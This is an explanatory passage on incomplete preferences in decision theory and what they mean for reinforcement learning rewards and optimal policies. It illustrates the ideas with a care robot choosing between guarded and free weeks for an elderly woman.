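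The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes incommensurable values, which have no common unit of measurement, from incomparable values, which cannot be ranked. Chang also points out that every comparison must be made in some respect. A stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in a particular respect, such as length or mass. The two weeks might therefore be easy to rank for safety and for independence, but not for how well the robot has looked after the woman. Chang has argued elsewhere that in some hard cases of this kind the options are comparable but "on a par", a relation distinct from better, worse and equally good. Completeness excludes this relation too.

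### Utilities that must all agree

In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann showed how much of utility theory survives without completeness. If preferences between lotteries are transitive and satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity, and there are finitely many outcomes, there is still a utility function u with this property:

if A ≻ B, then the expected utility of A is higher than that of B.

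Outcomes that are equally good also get equal utilities. But a higher utility no longer means that the designer prefers the outcome, because u also assigns numbers to outcomes that the designer cannot rank.

A set of utilities avoids this loss. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that, under a somewhat stronger continuity condition, there is a set U of utility functions such that

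A ≿ B exactly when, for every u in U, the expected value of u is at least as high under A as under B.

If the utilities disagree, the designer has no preference. In the example, two utilities are enough. One gives more weight to safety and the other to independence:

| Week | Safety-minded utility | Independence-minded utility |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | 6 | 3 |
| Guarded, better breakfasts | 7 | 4 |
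| Free | 4 | 8 |

Both utilities are higher for the better breakfasts, but they rank the free week differently, so it is unranked against both guarded weeks. The average of the two utilities is 4.5, 5.5 and 6 for the three weeks, and it satisfies Aumann's condition. So does a weighted average that gives the safety-minded utility a weight of 0.7, with values of 5.1, 6.1 and 5.2. The simple average puts the free week first and the weighted one puts it second, although the designer does not rank it against either guarded week.

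In reinforcement learning, the agent therefore needs a vector reward with one entry for each utility, and it should count one policy as better than another only if the first is Pareto-superior. The drawbacks are that this may leave many policies unranked and that the set of utilities may be large or even infinite.

### The argument against the reward hypothesis

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on Chang and Aumann to question completeness. They argue that a Markov reward can encode only goals that involve neither incomparability, as between happiness and justice, nor incommensurability, as between a walk on the beach and a breakfast.

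The argument is sound for incomparability, because a scalar reward gives any two histories returns that are either equal or ordered, so it cannot leave them unranked. The argument is weaker for incommensurability, because completeness does not require a common unit. Someone can prefer a walk to a breakfast without measuring both on the same scale. If the other axioms also hold, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows how to construct a common scale from the person's choices between lotteries. That scale summarizes their preferences and need not measure anything that walks and breakfasts have in common.

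Choosing one of two unranked options does not show that it is better, though a defender of the reward hypothesis might argue that an agent has to do something and that whatever it does reveals a preference. Someone who takes the guarded week today might take the free week tomorrow without having changed their mind. Bowling and colleagues themselves distinguish having no preference from indifference, and note that Aumann's theory does without the completeness axiom. Abel and colleagues want to keep rewards, but recommend that designers know what they give up by using one and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

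### What an optimal policy can still be

A goal that no reward represents may still have an optimal policy. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* calls a policy optimal if, after every history that can occur, it is at least as good as every alternative. This definition uses only preferences between lotteries over histories.

Completeness and transitivity do not guarantee that such a policy exists. In the paper's counterexample, an agent acts twice in an environment that responds at random. Judged from the start, the agent should use a certain action as little as possible, but after one particular opening, it should use that action as much as possible. No policy can satisfy both requirements.

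The paper proves that an optimal policy exists if the preferences also satisfy a condition called consistency. Consistency requires that if B is at least as good as A, mixing both with the same third lottery leaves B's mixture at least as good as A's. This is weaker than independence, because mixing may turn a strict preference into indifference. A planner can then work backward from the end of the task, choosing the best action after each history, and the resulting policy needs no randomness. The theorem does not require continuity, so it covers strict priorities. It also covers a delivery robot that prefers more deliveries when there is no chance of a collision, but otherwise considers only the size of that chance. This goal violates independence and continuity, so no reward can express it, but it still has an optimal policy.

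The theorem requires complete preferences only over lotteries of histories that can occur in the environment. If the woman cannot leave her home, the free week never happens, so it does not matter that the designer cannot rank it.

If both weeks are possible, the designer can use a weaker standard and accept any policy as long as no alternative is preferred to it. The designer can find such a policy with a scalar reward by maximizing a utility of Aumann's kind, because any preferred alternative would have a higher utility. With the simple average, the robot chooses the free week, and with the weighted one, it chooses the guarded week with better breakfasts. It never chooses the plain guarded week. But the reward doesn't show that both of the other weeks were acceptable. A robot that kept both utilities could notice that they disagree and ask the woman what she wants.

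Such a robot also has to remember which options it has turned down. It could switch from the guarded week with better breakfasts to the free week, since neither is better. It could then switch to the plain guarded week for the same reason, which is worse than what it started with. It can avoid this by comparing whole plans from the beginning or by keeping to one set of weights.

When preferences are circular, every pure policy in the circle loses to another. If the agent can mix policies, though, the equilibrium mixture is at least as good as every alternative when judged from the start, so it can count as optimal for a language model that answers a single prompt. Over several steps, however, that mixture may stop being optimal after a chance event, because preferring whichever policy wins more often can violate consistency, as it did when a failed operation reversed the order of two treatments.
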